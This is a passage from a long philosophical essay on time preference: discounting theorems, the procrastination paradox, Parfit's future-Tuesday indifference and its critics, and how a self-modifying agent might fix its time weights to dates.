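When g is 0.99, the sum in brackets is 100, so e is 0.1. When g is 1, every permanent rise eventually adds up to more than 10. A rise of 0.1 does so after a hundred years, and a rise of 0.001 after ten thousand. Any permanent rise is therefore better than the single good year, and no rise is worse, so no level is exactly as good. The same thing happens when g is above 1.

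A defender of equal weights or of a constant negative discount rate can reject constant-equivalence, because it amounts to assuming that a small enough benefit in every future year is worth less than one good year now. Someone who cares equally about all years thinks that a tiny benefit repeated forever is enormous. Koopmans derived constant-equivalence from continuity, the assumption that small changes in a stream don't cause jumps in its value. But his conclusion depends on counting a change as small if it is small in each year, however many years it affects, which comes close to assuming impatience.

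The date-based agent that cares most about the year 3026 can keep constant-equivalence if it gives up stationarity. Suppose its weights rise by 1 per cent a year until 3026 and fall by 1 per cent a year afterwards. The weights have a finite sum, so any stream with an upper and a lower limit has a definite value. If the wine doesn't improve, this agent opens the bottle in 3026, when the weight is highest.

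Impatience doesn't guarantee finite sums either. If the discount factor ρ is 0.5 and each year is worth twice the year before, every year adds the same discounted amount and the total is infinite. Koopmans had applied his conditions to every possible stream. Bleichrodt and colleagues found that this implies an upper limit on utility, which he had not anticipated. They remove the limit by considering only streams with a finite discounted total. In one of their examples, consumption can grow by a factor of α each year and consuming c is worth c^s, so ρ·α^s must be less than 1. With growth of 2 per cent and s equal to 1, ρ has to be below about 0.98.

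### Equal treatment of all generations

Economists often express neutrality between generations as a condition called anonymity, which holds that swapping the welfare of any two generations makes a stream of welfare neither better nor worse. Under the Pareto principle, a stream becomes better if at least one generation gains and none loses. Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete ranking of endless streams satisfies both conditions and is also continuous in Koopmans's sense. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that, even without continuity, no ranking that assigns each stream a number satisfies both conditions.

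A proof of Basu and Mitra's result needs only streams of 0s and 1s. All the fractions between 0 and 1 can be listed as r(1), r(2), r(3) and so on. For any real number p between 0 and 1, let x(p) be the stream that has a 1 in year n if r(n) is below p, and a 0 otherwise. Let y(p) be the same stream with its first 0 changed to a 1. By the Pareto principle, y(p) gets a higher number than x(p), so there is a gap between the two numbers.

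Now take a larger number q. The stream x(q) has a 1 everywhere that x(p) does, and infinitely many more. If it lacks the extra 1 in y(p), swapping two of its years supplies that 1 without changing its value, and the swapped stream still has 1s that y(p) lacks. So x(q) ranks above y(p), and the gap for q lies entirely above the gap for p. The gaps for different real numbers between 0 and 1 therefore never overlap. But each gap contains a fraction, and there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such numbering of streams can exist.

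Diamond's theorem follows from this one, because continuity and the Pareto principle together give every stream an equally good constant stream, whose level would be a number of the kind that Basu and Mitra ruled out. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) extends the result to the overtaking criterion, showing that no function always gives a stream a higher number than any stream it overtakes.

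A defender of neutrality can therefore keep anonymity and the Pareto principle by ranking streams without assigning them numerical values. Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying both conditions exist, though William Zame later showed that nobody can describe one explicitly. Someone who wants a usable rule must also accept an incomplete ranking, in which some streams can't be compared. The economist Asheim counts this as a drawback of undiscounted utilitarianism and of lexicographic maximin, which compares the worst-off generations first and looks at better-off ones only to break ties.

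Neither theorem is a problem for negative time preference. An agent that gives later generations more weight has already rejected anonymity.

### Giving both the present and the future a say

Chichilnisky replaced equal treatment of every generation with a weaker demand, that neither the present nor the future should be a dictator. Let W(a) be the number that a criterion gives to stream a. The present is a dictator if, whenever W(a) > W(b), there is some year N such that

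W(a(1), …, a(k), c) > W(b(1), …, b(k), d)

for every k above N and all possible continuations c and d. In other words, what happens after some date can never change the ranking. The future is a dictator if what happens to the first k generations can never change it, however large k is.

Discounting creates a dictatorship of the present. If each year is worth between 0 and 1 and has a weight of 0.95^t, everything from year 200 onwards adds at most 0.0007 to the total, so it cannot overturn a larger lead from earlier years. Chichilnisky claims that at a discount rate of 5 per cent, the Earth's whole output 200 years from now is worth a few hundred thousand dollars today, about the price of an apartment. This figure is much too low, because the rate shrinks values over that period by a factor of about 17,000. An annual output of 20 trillion dollars would still be worth more than a billion today,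 though even that is a strangely low price for the output of the whole Earth.

Long-run averages make the future a dictator. Chichilnisky shows that the overtaking criterion and Ramsey's criterion also fail her conditions, as does a rule based on John Rawls's work that considers only the worst-off generation. Chichilnisky (2013), in *Sustainable Development*, restates her conditions and two theorems, which prove that some criteria satisfy them and describe what those criteria look like. A simple example adds a discounted sum to a term for the level at which the stream settles:

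W(a) = a(0) + 0.95·a(1) + 0.95·0.95·a(2) + … + 20 · (long-run level of a).

This criterion assigns a number to every stream that has a long-run level, and a gain to any generation raises that number. By Basu and Mitra's theorem, no criterion of this kind can treat all generations equally. This one gives earlier generations more weight than later ones and counts the long run only as a whole.

A criterion like this can still leave an agent without a best plan. Suppose a society can found a nature reserve once, at a cost of 30, and the reserve then yields a benefit of 1 every year for ever. The benefits are worth 20 when discounted to the founding year, so founding the reserve in year t adds −10 · 0.95^t to the discounted sum. The long-run level adds another 20, whatever the founding year. The total is 10 if the society founds the reserve now, about 14 in year 10 and about 19.2 in year 50, but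 0 if it never does. Each year of delay increases the total, as with the bottle.

### Trusting a later self to act

The procrastination paradox is a related puzzle from agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. An agent wants to press a button at least once and doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or leave the job to its later self. The agent expects its later self to have the same goal and reason equally well, and so to either press the button or leave the job to a still later self that will. So it concludes that it needn't press the button today. Each later self reasons in the same way, so the agent never presses the button.

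*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* puts this reasoning in terms of probabilities. Let A(i) be the claim that the agent presses the button on day i, and B(i) the claim that it does so on day i or later. If the agent gives B(i+1) a probability below 1, it must press the button on day i. Otherwise it may do as it likes. It gets these probabilities from an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about agents that consult it. Suppose B(i) had a probability below 1. Then B(i+1) would too, so the agent would press the button on day i and B(i) would be certain, which is a contradiction. Every B(i) must therefore have a probability of 1. But this doesn't require any A(i) to be true, so the agent can follow its rule, be certain every day that it will press the button later, and never press it.

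Unlike the owner of the bottle, this agent has a best plan, because no plan could be better than pressing the button today. Its mistake is in what it believes about itself. One commenter on the post compares the reasoning to a proof by induction with no base case, since each day's confidence rests on the next day's.

The owner of the bottle has no policy that it can predict correctly and still want to follow every year. Suppose it plans to open the bottle in year t. Its later self could get at least 1.01^(t+1) by opening it a year later, so waiting would be better if that later self chose well. The owner therefore never opens the bottle. But if it foresees that, waiting is worth nothing, and it should open the bottle now.

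The repairs are similar too. If each self must lower a countdown when it hands the job to the next, the countdown eventually ends and some self presses the button. Discounting also works, because if pressing the button on day t is worth 0.99^t, the agent presses it today, even if it is certain that it would otherwise press it tomorrow. The post mentions a more general proposal, which requires that sufficiently late actions make little difference to total utility. One participant doubts this and asks whether a wonderful civilisation that lasts for a finite time could ever be almost as good as one that never ends. Anyone who answers no rejects the kind of continuity from which Koopmans derived impatience.

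An agent can also trust its later selves too little. If it acts only on what it can prove, it can't approve a later self that reasons exactly as it does, because Löb's theorem prevents a consistent logical system of the usual kind from proving in general that whatever it proves is true. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) instead study agents that maximise expected utility, and sketch conditions under which these agents keep their properties over time.

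### Irrational, or only without a best option?

A missing best plan is weak evidence that a preference is irrational. If someone offered to pay a woman whatever sum she named, she would have no best answer, but it would still be reasonable for her to want more money. She would go wrong only if she kept thinking of larger sums and never named one. Similarly, the agent that owns the bottle goes wrong only if it waits forever. It could bind itself to open the bottle in year 1000, which is far better than never opening it, though it would have no good reason to choose year 1000 over year 1001.

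Preferences that don't fit on a numerical scale need not conflict either. Someone may care about health first and use wealth only to break ties. If both can vary continuously, no single numerical scale can represent this ranking, but the ranking is still consistent. Incomparable streams are a greater practical problem, because an agent's preferences don't determine which one to choose, so an agent that has to choose needs a further rule.

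Whether an agent has a best plan in an endless future depends as much on its options as on its preferences. The same weights that give the owner of the bottle no best plan give the owner of the fortune a definite one, and a large enough risk of loss gives the owner of the bottle one too. Ordinary impatience can also leave an agent with no best plan. An agent that discounts at 3 per cent a year has no best year to open a bottle whose value grows by 4 per cent a year. These cases count against a critic who argues that a preference is defective if it fails to guide choice in an endless future, because preferences are supposed to guide choice.

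## Ask whether a consistent preference about time can still be a mistake

The agent that cares most about the year 3026 keeps to its plans, and it has a best plan when its options are suitable. A critic may still say that it cares about the wrong thing. Philosophers have debated this kind of criticism mainly through Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays.

### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

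The blog post *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007) quotes Parfit's description of the man. He is a hedonist, so he cares about the quality of his experiences, and he cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. He minds pain as much as anyone does when a Tuesday arrives, but until then he gives that day's pleasures and pains no weight, so he would rather face agony on a Tuesday than slight pain on another day. Parfit stipulates that this indifference is a bare fact.

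Suppose on Monday the man must choose between 100 units of pain on Tuesday and 1 unit on Wednesday. He gives Tuesday a weight of 0 and Wednesday a weight of 1, so he chooses Tuesday. He knows what will happen, his choice serves his preferences, and his Monday ranking of the options contains no contradiction. He is consistent in this sense, but he isn't time-consistent, because on Tuesday he gives both days a weight of 1 and wishes he had chosen Wednesday. A critic could object to this reversal without saying anything about Tuesdays.

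Podgorski uses Garfield instead of Parfit's man for a similar reason. Parfit's man treats Tuesdays differently from other days, and future Tuesdays differently from present ones, and either distinction might be the mistake. Garfield hates pain on any Monday, past or future. He distinguishes only between days of the week, so his plans are stable.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that such preferences can be irrational even if they involve no false belief. He replies to Hume's argument that desires can't be false by pointing out that people have reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing, and that a desire may fail to provide a reason for acting. Someone's reason for reading a book is usually something that makes it worth reading, such as its wit or what it explains, rather than her desire to read it. If nothing about an outcome makes it worth wanting, the desire for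 it gives no reason to bring it about. Parfit's simplest example is someone who wants to suffer great pain at some future time, although he knows that he will hate it and that it won't ease his guilt or help him in any other way.

Parfit uses "irrational" to mean open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree. He also allows that an irrational desire can provide a reason indirectly. A claustrophobic person who knows that a small room is safe still has a reason to leave it, because her desire to get out makes her intensely dislike being there. Garfield would have this kind of reason if his hatred of Monday pain made the pain feel worse, but Podgorski stipulates that Monday pain feels the same as pain on any other day.

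Some philosophers hope to avoid judging desires directly. They say that people have reason to do what they would want if they knew the facts and thought clearly, and they expect that nobody would then ignore Tuesdays. Parfit answers that this expectation may rest on a definition or a prediction. If people with the Tuesday preference are defined as not thinking clearly, the definition already includes a judgment about which desires are irrational. If it is a prediction, it may be false, because the man might think as clearly as anyone and still not care about Tuesdays.

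Parfit objects, in a passage Podgorski quotes, that the man cares less "because of a property which is purely positional, and which draws an arbitrary line". Podgorski doubts that it matters much whether the property is purely positional. A mother may care more about a pain because it is her child's, even though whose pain it is, like the day it falls on, isn't part of how the pain feels. The objection therefore depends on the line being arbitrary. There may be a reason to care more about one's own child, but there seems to be none to care less about Tuesdays.

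### Street's reply

In her paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference", Sharon Street defends the man in Parfit's example. She discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", people whose aims are bizarre but whose attitudes fit together perfectly, and argues that such a person no longer seems obviously irrational once we imagine him in detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to her, describes two ways she fills in the example.

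In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight, as Parfit's description suggests. His earlier selves arrange for his Tuesday self to suffer so that later selves avoid a smaller pain, and the Tuesday self tries to undo this. It is almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. The earlier selves may be treating the Tuesday self badly, but that is a moral objection and doesn't show that any of them is irrational.

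In the second, the man, whom Street calls Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays. His psychology changes in a weekly cycle, perhaps because his species has a strange evolutionary history, and on Tuesdays he feels pain without being troubled by it. The post compares him to a Buddhist monk who detaches himself from the pain of hot coals. Indy doesn't suffer from Tuesday pain in the ordinary way, so it seems sensible for him to have his operations on Tuesdays.

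The post objects that Indy isn't indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one day that pain had stopped troubling him and infer that it was Tuesday. His preference may therefore depend on his state of mind, which happens to follow the calendar. A proper test needs a man whose psychology is the same every day and who cares less about Tuesday pain only because it falls on a Tuesday. If this man mistakes a Tuesday for a Wednesday, he will find pain as agonising as ever.

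The post then offers a choice that distinguishes the two men. An imaginary machine that can produce any experience will give each man either intense suffering on Tuesday or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If necessary, it will keep him from detaching himself on Tuesday by making him believe it is Wednesday. The man who is indifferent to Tuesdays as such chooses Tuesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is trying to suffer less and was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he can no longer defend his choice by saying that Tuesday pain doesn't make him suffer.

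This dilemma shows that Indy's good sense can't be used to defend the other man, but it doesn't identify the other man's mistake. The post then relies on the intuition that his indifference is still irrational. A defender of Street could reply that the man is only very strange, since his aims fit together and he knows what he is choosing. The intuition may also be unreliable. One commenter who shares it admits to filling in details that the story leaves open.

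The agent that cares most about 3026 raises the same issue. Its preference is pure, so it values a meal in 3026 more than an equally enjoyable meal in 3025. If it instead expected people in 3026 to enjoy their lives more, it would resemble Indy, and its preference would be easy to understand.

### The case for treating all times alike

Near bias is much more common than indifference to Tuesdays, but Parfit (1995) thought the two attitudes were similar enough to compare usefully. People sometimes postpone an ordeal even though they know the delay will make it worse. Parfit held that the delay itself doesn't justify postponing the ordeal, and that the extra pain is a reason not to. Pain doesn't hurt less because it comes later, and the ordeal will still happen to them.

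Temporal neutrality is the view that rationality requires equal concern for all times. Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1884 that "the mere difference of priority and posteriority in time" is not a reasonable ground for caring more about one moment of consciousness than another. Frank Ramsey, writing about how much a nation should save, called the discounting of later enjoyments ethically indefensible and blamed it on weak imagination. John Rawls agreed with Sidgwick about individuals. In a passage quoted in *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting* (Smartt 2021), Rawls allowed people to give more weight to a near benefit if it is more certain, and to consider how their situation and capacity for enjoyment will change. But he denied that nearness itself could justify choosing a smaller present good over a greater future one.

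Ramsey's charge is ethical, while Sidgwick and Rawls make claims about rationality. An agent could treat future people unfairly without being mistaken about its own aims. But Sidgwick's principle rules out caring more about either tomorrow or 3026 merely because of its date.

Meghan Sullivan's version of the argument starts from the principle that a prudentially rational agent's preferences are "insensitive to arbitrary differences" at any given time. A difference is arbitrary if it gives no reason to prefer one thing to another. If the time of an experience is an arbitrary difference, a preference based on it is irrational. The principle still allows a preference for chocolate ice cream over vanilla, because someone with that preference normally likes the taste of chocolate more, and liking a taste is a reason to choose it.

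Followers of Hume reject the principle because they think basic preferences need no reasons. Podgorski describes two less radical replies. Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson suggest that some grounds for a preference are neutral, counting neither for nor against it, and that rationality permits preferences based on them. Morality seems to work similarly, since an act is permissible if there is no moral reason for or against it.

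The other reply is that Garfield's preference creates its own reason. If people have reason to satisfy their desires, Garfield has reason to choose pain on a Tuesday over equal pain on a Monday, because he wants to. On some theories of well-being, satisfying this desire is even good for him. Podgorski concedes that this is odd, since Garfield can't have formed the preference for a reason that it created. But Garfield might form it arbitrarily and later keep it for that reason.

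Critics of near bias also argue that it leads people to choose what is worse for themselves. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, tests this objection on an imaginary man, Proximus, who prefers a much worse pain later to a mild pain soon, knows the facts, and has no wish to be different. Someone who thinks rationality means pursuing one's own interests will say that Proximus knowingly chooses the worse pain. Proximus replies that he considers both how bad a pain is and how soon it will come. Parfit thinks the best objection to this reply is that delaying a pain won't make it any less painful when it comes.

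The believer in self-interest can't use that objection, because a pain is no less painful if someone else feels it. If he may care more about a pain because it is his own, he needs to explain why Proximus may not care more about a pain because it is near. He can reply that a later pain is still Proximus's own, but this shows only that time and personal identity are different, not that one matters and the other doesn't. An impartial critic, who counts all people and all times equally, can use the objection without this difficulty. The thousand-year agent therefore has to answer the objection when such a critic raises it, even though the agent also counts all people equally.

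Parfit also points out that most people aren't neutral between past and future. He imagines waking up in hospital unable to remember whether he had a painful ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a painful one-hour operation later today. He would be relieved to learn that he had already had the ten-hour operation. Most people share this preference and don't consider it irrational. If they are right, a critic of near bias can't assume that the timing of a pain never matters.

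Some neutralists reply that preferring pain to be past is irrational too. They argue that people show this bias only about pleasures and pains, and only about their own, which would suggest that it responds to something irrelevant. But *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*, by Latham and colleagues, reports recent experiments in which people also showed the bias about other people's experiences and about events that involve no pleasure or pain. These results remove one argument against the bias, but they don't show that it is rational.

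### Whether anyone has a pure time preference

The philosopher Craig Callender objects instead that the neutralist's principle applies only to pure time preferences, which nobody has. People's bodies and tastes change as they age, they know they will die, and physical processes such as increasing entropy affect everything they plan. Their preferences about time always reflect some of these facts. To find a pure preference, Callender says, we would have to imagine worlds "so remote as to have little relevance" to how people should discount.

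Greene replies in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* that a preference can be partly arbitrary. Suppose someone wants one cookie now instead of two tomorrow, partly because tomorrow's cookies are less certain and partly because the one cookie comes sooner. The uncertainty is a reasonable ground for the preference, but it doesn't make the timing a reasonable ground too. Greene compares this person to someone who chooses a fish and chip shop because it is cheap and because its food is likely to make him ill. The risk of illness would be a bad reason to choose a shop even if nobody ever chose one for that reason alone.

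Smartt adds that an agent can treat a relevant fact arbitrarily by giving it too much weight. Waiting a week for a doughnut may be unpleasant, which is a reason to want it today. But someone who greatly overestimates how unpleasant the wait will be has a faulty preference, although it isn't a pure time preference.

The harder problem is telling what a preference depends on. An agent accused of caring about dates can always describe its preference differently, much as the agent that favours 3026 could include the date in the value of a meal. Smartt compares this with an example from John Broome. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. He can break this cycle by claiming that staying at home after refusing to go mountaineering is cowardly, and therefore a different option from simply staying at home. If every such description is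 allowed, no one ever violates the rule against cycles.

Broome answers that some differences are too slight to justify a preference. This rules out Maurice's new description of his preferences, but it requires a judgment about which differences matter, and someone who thinks that preferences need no justification will reject it. Jamie Dreier answers instead that Maurice either has the preferences the new description attributes to him or doesn't, so the description may be false. Smartt applies Dreier's answer to time. There may be a fact about whether a man cares about nearness or only about risk, even if observers can't tell.

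These replies answer Callender's objection to the principle but don't show that the principle is true. Greene accepts that experiments haven't proved that people care about nearness itself. This problem doesn't arise for the thousand-year agent, because we have stipulated its weights.

Greene also argues that the neutralist's argument can't support exponential discounting. An anarchist who thinks all taxation is theft opposes both flat and progressive taxes, so his argument doesn't favor a flat tax. Likewise, someone who thinks time should have no influence is arguing for a discount rate of zero, not just a constant one.

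### Weaker ties to a later self

A defender of near bias can also try to justify it. Parfit suggested that people have special reason to care about their own future partly because of psychological connections between their present and future selves, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention, or keeping a belief or character trait. A person usually has fewer of these connections to her more distant future, so she may reasonably care less about it. On this view, she discounts for the loss of connections, and time matters only because it usually brings that loss.

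Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, argues that the standard version of this defence justifies only a form of discounting that others can exploit. He assumes that each connection has a constant chance of ending in any short period, but that some kinds last longer than others. For example, suppose half of Alice's connections are memories with a 50 per cent chance of ending each year, and the other half are traits with a 5 per cent chance. The expected share of her present connections that survive for T years is

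Conn(T) = 0.5 · 0.5^T + 0.5 · 0.95^T.

If Alice uses these shares as her weights, delaying a benefit from now to next year lowers its value by 27.5 per cent. Delaying it from year 10 to year 11 lowers its value by only about 5 per cent, because nearly all the connections that last ten years are traits. She therefore prefers 12 units of well-being in year 11 (worth 3.4 to her now) to 10 units in year 10 (worth 3.0). But by year 10 she will have formed new memories. If half of her connections are again short-lived, she will value the 12 units at 8.7 and take the 10 instead.

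The blackbird at the raspberry bush had weights with a similar shape to Alice's, but it kept to its plans because its later weights were its original ones rescaled. Alice's weights restart from the steep part of the curve because she keeps forming new short-lived connections.

Ahmed illustrates the loss with another set of weights. Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, so she gives up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday. On Tuesday she values a Thursday unit at only 0.2 of a Wednesday unit, so she gives up 40 units on Thursday for 10 more on Wednesday. She ends with 50 units on each day instead of 60.

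Unlike the agent that could foresee the trader's plan, Alice can't protect herself just by looking ahead. Suppose she knows that, whatever she does on Monday, she will get the second offer and accept it. If she refuses the first offer, she will end with 70 units on Wednesday and 20 on Thursday, which are worth 86 to her on Monday. If she accepts it, she will end with 50 on each day, worth 90. So she still accepts both. She could do better only by binding herself on Monday to refuse the second offer.

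Parfit also thought that continuity gives people a reason to care about their future. A person is continuous with a later self if a chain of strong connections links them, even if few connections link them directly. Continuity doesn't come in degrees, so it doesn't weaken with time. Counting continuity makes the weights inconsistent even if all connections end at the same rate. Suppose that, for a self T years away, continuity contributes a fixed 0.5 to the weight and connections contribute 0.5 · 0.9^T. The weight falls by 5 per cent in the first year but by only 1.1 per cent between years 20 and 21.

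If all connections ended at the same rate and only connections mattered, Alice's weights would be exponential and Ahmed's argument wouldn't apply. He grants that the actual rates are an empirical question, but it seems likely that strong hopes last longer than memories of ordinary sights. Someone who doubts that exploitability proves irrationality can still defend Alice. Ahmed claims only that her inefficiency gives us grounds to call her irrational.

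Podgorski asks whether weaker connections are a good reason to discount at all. Connections don't always weaken with time. If a hormonal disorder is about to change someone's personality for a week, she may be more closely connected to herself next month than to herself tomorrow, so by this reasoning she should favour the later time. It is also unclear why a change in her beliefs should make her pleasure matter less. People are connected to one another in some of the same ways, and it would be wrong to care less about a stranger's suffering because he has different opinions.

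Jeff McMahan supports the defence with an example. A twenty-year-old has a disease that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty more good years but erase her memories and change her character and values. McMahan thinks most people would doubt that taking it is rational. Podgorski doesn't share this intuition, and suggests that anyone who refuses may be protecting her present projects and relationships. These may matter more to her than goals she doesn't yet have, even if she doesn't discount later pleasure.

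Podgorski tests this explanation with another case. Jekyll needs a painful operation. It lasts one hour if he has it before taking a pill that removes his memories and changes his personality for a day, and two hours if he has it while the pill is working. If the twenty-year-old refused treatment only because she discounted her later self, and every year was equally good, she would have to give that self less than a twelfth of the weight she gives her present self. With the same discount, Jekyll would count the two hours as less than ten minutes and choose the longer operation. Podgorski thinks Jekyll should clearly choose the shorter one. If so, weak connections to a later self don't justify caring less about its pain, though they may justify caring less about its projects.

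Dale Dorsey offers a related defence, that people are allowed to give special weight to their friends and families, so perhaps they may also favour the selves they care about most. Podgorski replies that the usual reasons for favouring friends, such as shared experiences and promises, apply no more to a near future self than to a distant one. The preference can't justify itself either, just as a man who favours people with green eyes doesn't justify this by pointing out that he does.

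### An argument for favouring earlier dates

Saad (2023) argues in *The Sooner the Better* that there is a reason to prefer good events to happen earlier and bad events later. This reason doesn't depend on nearness to the present, so it also applies to past events. On his view, a good event ten thousand years ago would be slightly better than an otherwise identical one yesterday.

Saad imagines that an oracle he can trust completely wakes him each morning, and he must decide whether to eat a bowl of blueberries now or later. On the first day, she tells him that the growing block theory of time is true, on which the past and present exist but the future doesn't, so reality grows as events happen. She adds that past experiences keep their value, that time will end, and that if two good events are otherwise similar, the one that exists for longer is better. Eating the blueberries now would make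 that event exist for longer before time ends, so he gets up and eats them.

Each night the oracle erases his memory, and each new day she tells him less. On the second day, she doesn't say whether longer existence adds value. Saad thinks it might, and finds this more plausible than the idea that it takes value away, so earlier blueberries still have a higher expected value. On the third day, she doesn't say whether past events keep their value. If they don't, the time of breakfast makes no difference, and if they do, earlier is better.

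On the fourth day, the oracle doesn't say which theory of time is true. Saad must consider the shrinking block theory, on which future events exist but stop existing once they are past, so later events exist for longer. He argues that this possibility doesn't cancel the growing block theory's support for earlier events, because the growing block theory is more plausible and because some cosmological models make the past far shorter than the future, which increases the extra time that the growing block theory gives to earlier events. Finally, the oracle says nothing. Saad claims that he should still prefer the earlier breakfast, and that people today are in a similar position.

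Podgorski objects to the link between existence and value because a person feels more pleasure when a pleasure lasts longer, but not when a finished pleasure merely remains part of reality. Saad anticipates this distinction and argues that if past and present events exist in the same way, longer existence might add value in both cases. For his argument to work, he only needs to find this more likely than the opposite.

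The preference Saad defends would in any case be weak. He says his argument applies only to choices between events that are otherwise equally good, and doesn't come close to supporting a discount rate. If an event's value were proportional to how long it exists, and time had another 100 billion years to run, delaying the event by a thousand years would lower its value by only one part in a hundred million. The thousand-year agent therefore has a slight reason to favour tomorrow, but almost any advantage of the later date would outweigh it. If the shrinking block theory were much more plausible, the same reasoning would favour later dates.

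### Lives that get better

Many people want good things to come later, but not always because they give later times more weight. *Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias* cites evidence that people sometimes prefer pleasant events to be further off and unpleasant ones to come sooner. Parfit explains some such choices by the preference for pains to be in the past and pleasures in the future. On his tenth birthday, for example, he decided always to eat the marzipan on his cake last.

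Dread can also hide near bias. In one of Parfit's examples, he can have a painful treatment now or wait a year for new equipment that will make it half as painful. He also cares half as much about pain a year away, so the later pain matters to him only a quarter as much as the pain of treatment now. But waiting would mean a year of dread, which may be worse than the immediate treatment even after discounting, so he may choose to have the pain now despite his near bias.

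Podgorski distinguishes wanting a life that improves as it goes on from caring about times as such. He compares the wish for an improving life to wanting to have children with a spouse. Someone who wants that cares whether the children come before or after the wedding, but she needn't prefer one date to another.

Choices can show the difference between this wish and a negative time preference. Suppose a woman who wants her life to improve expects her next three years to be worth 2, 4 and 4, and she can add 2 units to the first or second year. The result would be 4, 4, 4 or 2, 6, 4. If she dislikes decline, she may choose the first year. An agent with a negative time preference chooses the second, because it gives later years more weight.

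Suppose the third year will be worth 6 instead of 4. The options become 4, 4, 6 and 2, 6, 6, neither of which includes a decline. The woman no longer has her original reason to choose the first year, but the other agent's choice doesn't change. Her choice between the first two years can therefore depend on the third, which violates the independence condition in Koopmans's result. Her preferences can still be time-consistent if she keeps judging her life as a whole, including the years she has already lived.

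The wish for improvement is easier to defend as non-arbitrary than a preference for late dates. A life in which someone learns from failure and then succeeds may be better than one in which the same successes come first and the failures undo them. This defence is weaker if the episodes are unconnected pleasures that happen to get stronger. It also doesn't justify caring more about the year 3026. If the woman's whole life took place a thousand years later, its parts would come in the same order, so she would have no reason to prefer it. An agent with a constant negative discount rate, however, would prefer the later life.

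### Criticising structure or content

Greene distinguishes three views with a pair of choices. Someone prefers one cookie now to two tomorrow, but prefers two cookies in eight days to one cookie in seven days. A neutralist thinks her first choice is already a mistake if she makes it partly because the single cookie comes sooner. Many economists object only to the combination, because in a week she will want to change her second choice. A permissivist such as Callender finds nothing irrational in either choice or in the change of mind, since her preferences don't conflict at any one time.

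Greene thinks the economists' position is hard to maintain. If rationality allows different people to discount at different rates, it is unclear why one person must keep the same rate throughout her life. He suspects that economists once disliked time discounting itself. William Stanley Jevons wrote in 1871 that, allowing for uncertainty, future pleasures and pains should affect us as much as present ones. Economists later stopped criticising what people want and, Greene thinks, settled for criticising preferences that change over time.

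But someone who refuses to judge the content of preferences may still have reason to criticise such changes. The agent that postpones its job for ever loses all of the job's value, though each of its successive selves would rather do the job at once than never. A critic can point this out without saying what the agent should want. This criticism supports time consistency, or at least some way of coping with inconsistency, but not exponential discounting in particular.

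The neutralist must also claim that some consistent preferences are mistaken because of their content. Greene suggests that if we can criticise any preference for its content, we can criticise near bias, since a near-biased person chooses a life that is worse by her own standards because of a distinction that seems arbitrary. A permissivist can answer that this person cares about when good things happen as well as how much good her life contains. Even Greene might allow a very slight near bias if life were endless, so that people didn't postpone their pleasures for ever.

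Podgorski concludes that arbitrariness is the strongest objection to preferences such as Garfield's, but that it requires us to reject several popular views about reasons and desires. Some readers will conclude that the objection is weaker than it first seemed. Parfit instead concludes that theories which can't condemn such preferences are false. The two sides may agree about everything the agent that favours 3026 believes, chooses and achieves, and both can accept Bostrom's point that such an agent could plan superbly. They disagree about whether the agent also needs a reason to care more about that year in order to be rational.

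## Ask whether the preference survives when the agent can change itself

An agent that can rewrite itself may not keep a preference about time, whether or not that preference needs a reason. People have little control over how much they care about next year, but a computer program might be able to edit the numbers that represent its goals. It has a reason to do so if the weights it gives to different times today conflict with the weights it will give them tomorrow.

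### Turning delays into dates

Suppose an agent gives full weight to benefits in the coming year, half weight to later benefits up to a hundred years ahead, and no weight to anything after that. These weights depend on delay, so both limits move forward as time passes. In 2026 the agent foresees that in 2060 it will have to choose between 10 units of good immediately and 15 units in 2070. In 2026 it gives both rewards half weight, valuing them at 5 and 7.5, so it wants its later self to wait. But in 2060 it will give the immediate reward full weight and the later one still only half, so it will compare 10 with 7.5 and take the 10.

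The agent can prevent this in 2026 by replacing "from now" with "from 2026" in its own goals. Then, no matter when it makes a choice, it gives full weight to benefits up to 2027, half weight to benefits after that up to 2126, and none to later ones. In 2060 it still values the two rewards at 5 and 7.5, so it waits. The new weights are time-consistent because they are tied to fixed dates.

The rewrite also changes what the agent will care about in 2100.

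| Year of the benefit | Weight in 2100 without the rewrite | Weight in 2100 after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2120 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2150 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2210 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that in 2100 the agent can produce either 10 units in 2120 or 100 units in 2150. The rewrite makes it choose the 10 units instead of the 100. The agent of 2026 counts this as an improvement, because it never cared about 2150. From 2127 onwards the rewritten agent gives every option a value of zero, so it has no preferences.

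The 2126 cut-off is arbitrary, since it would have been 2130 if the agent had rewritten itself in 2030. But once the date is fixed, the agent has no reason to move it. If it restored the moving limits in 2100, its later selves would spend resources on years after 2126, which it does not value.

If an agent gives events n years away the weight d(n) and rewrites itself in year s, it will afterwards give year t the weight d(t−s). The result depends heavily on the shape of the original curve. An agent with weights 1/(1+n) always gives next year half the weight of this year. If it fixes its weights in 2026, then in 2125 it will give that year a weight of 1/100 and the next year 1/101, a difference of only about 1 per cent, so a very impatient agent will have become patient. The agent that kept postponing its job because it always gave tomorrow twice the weight of today would fix its preference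 on one particular day, and would do the job when that day came. The delay-based version of the thousand-year agent would turn into the date-based version, which permanently cares most about 3026.

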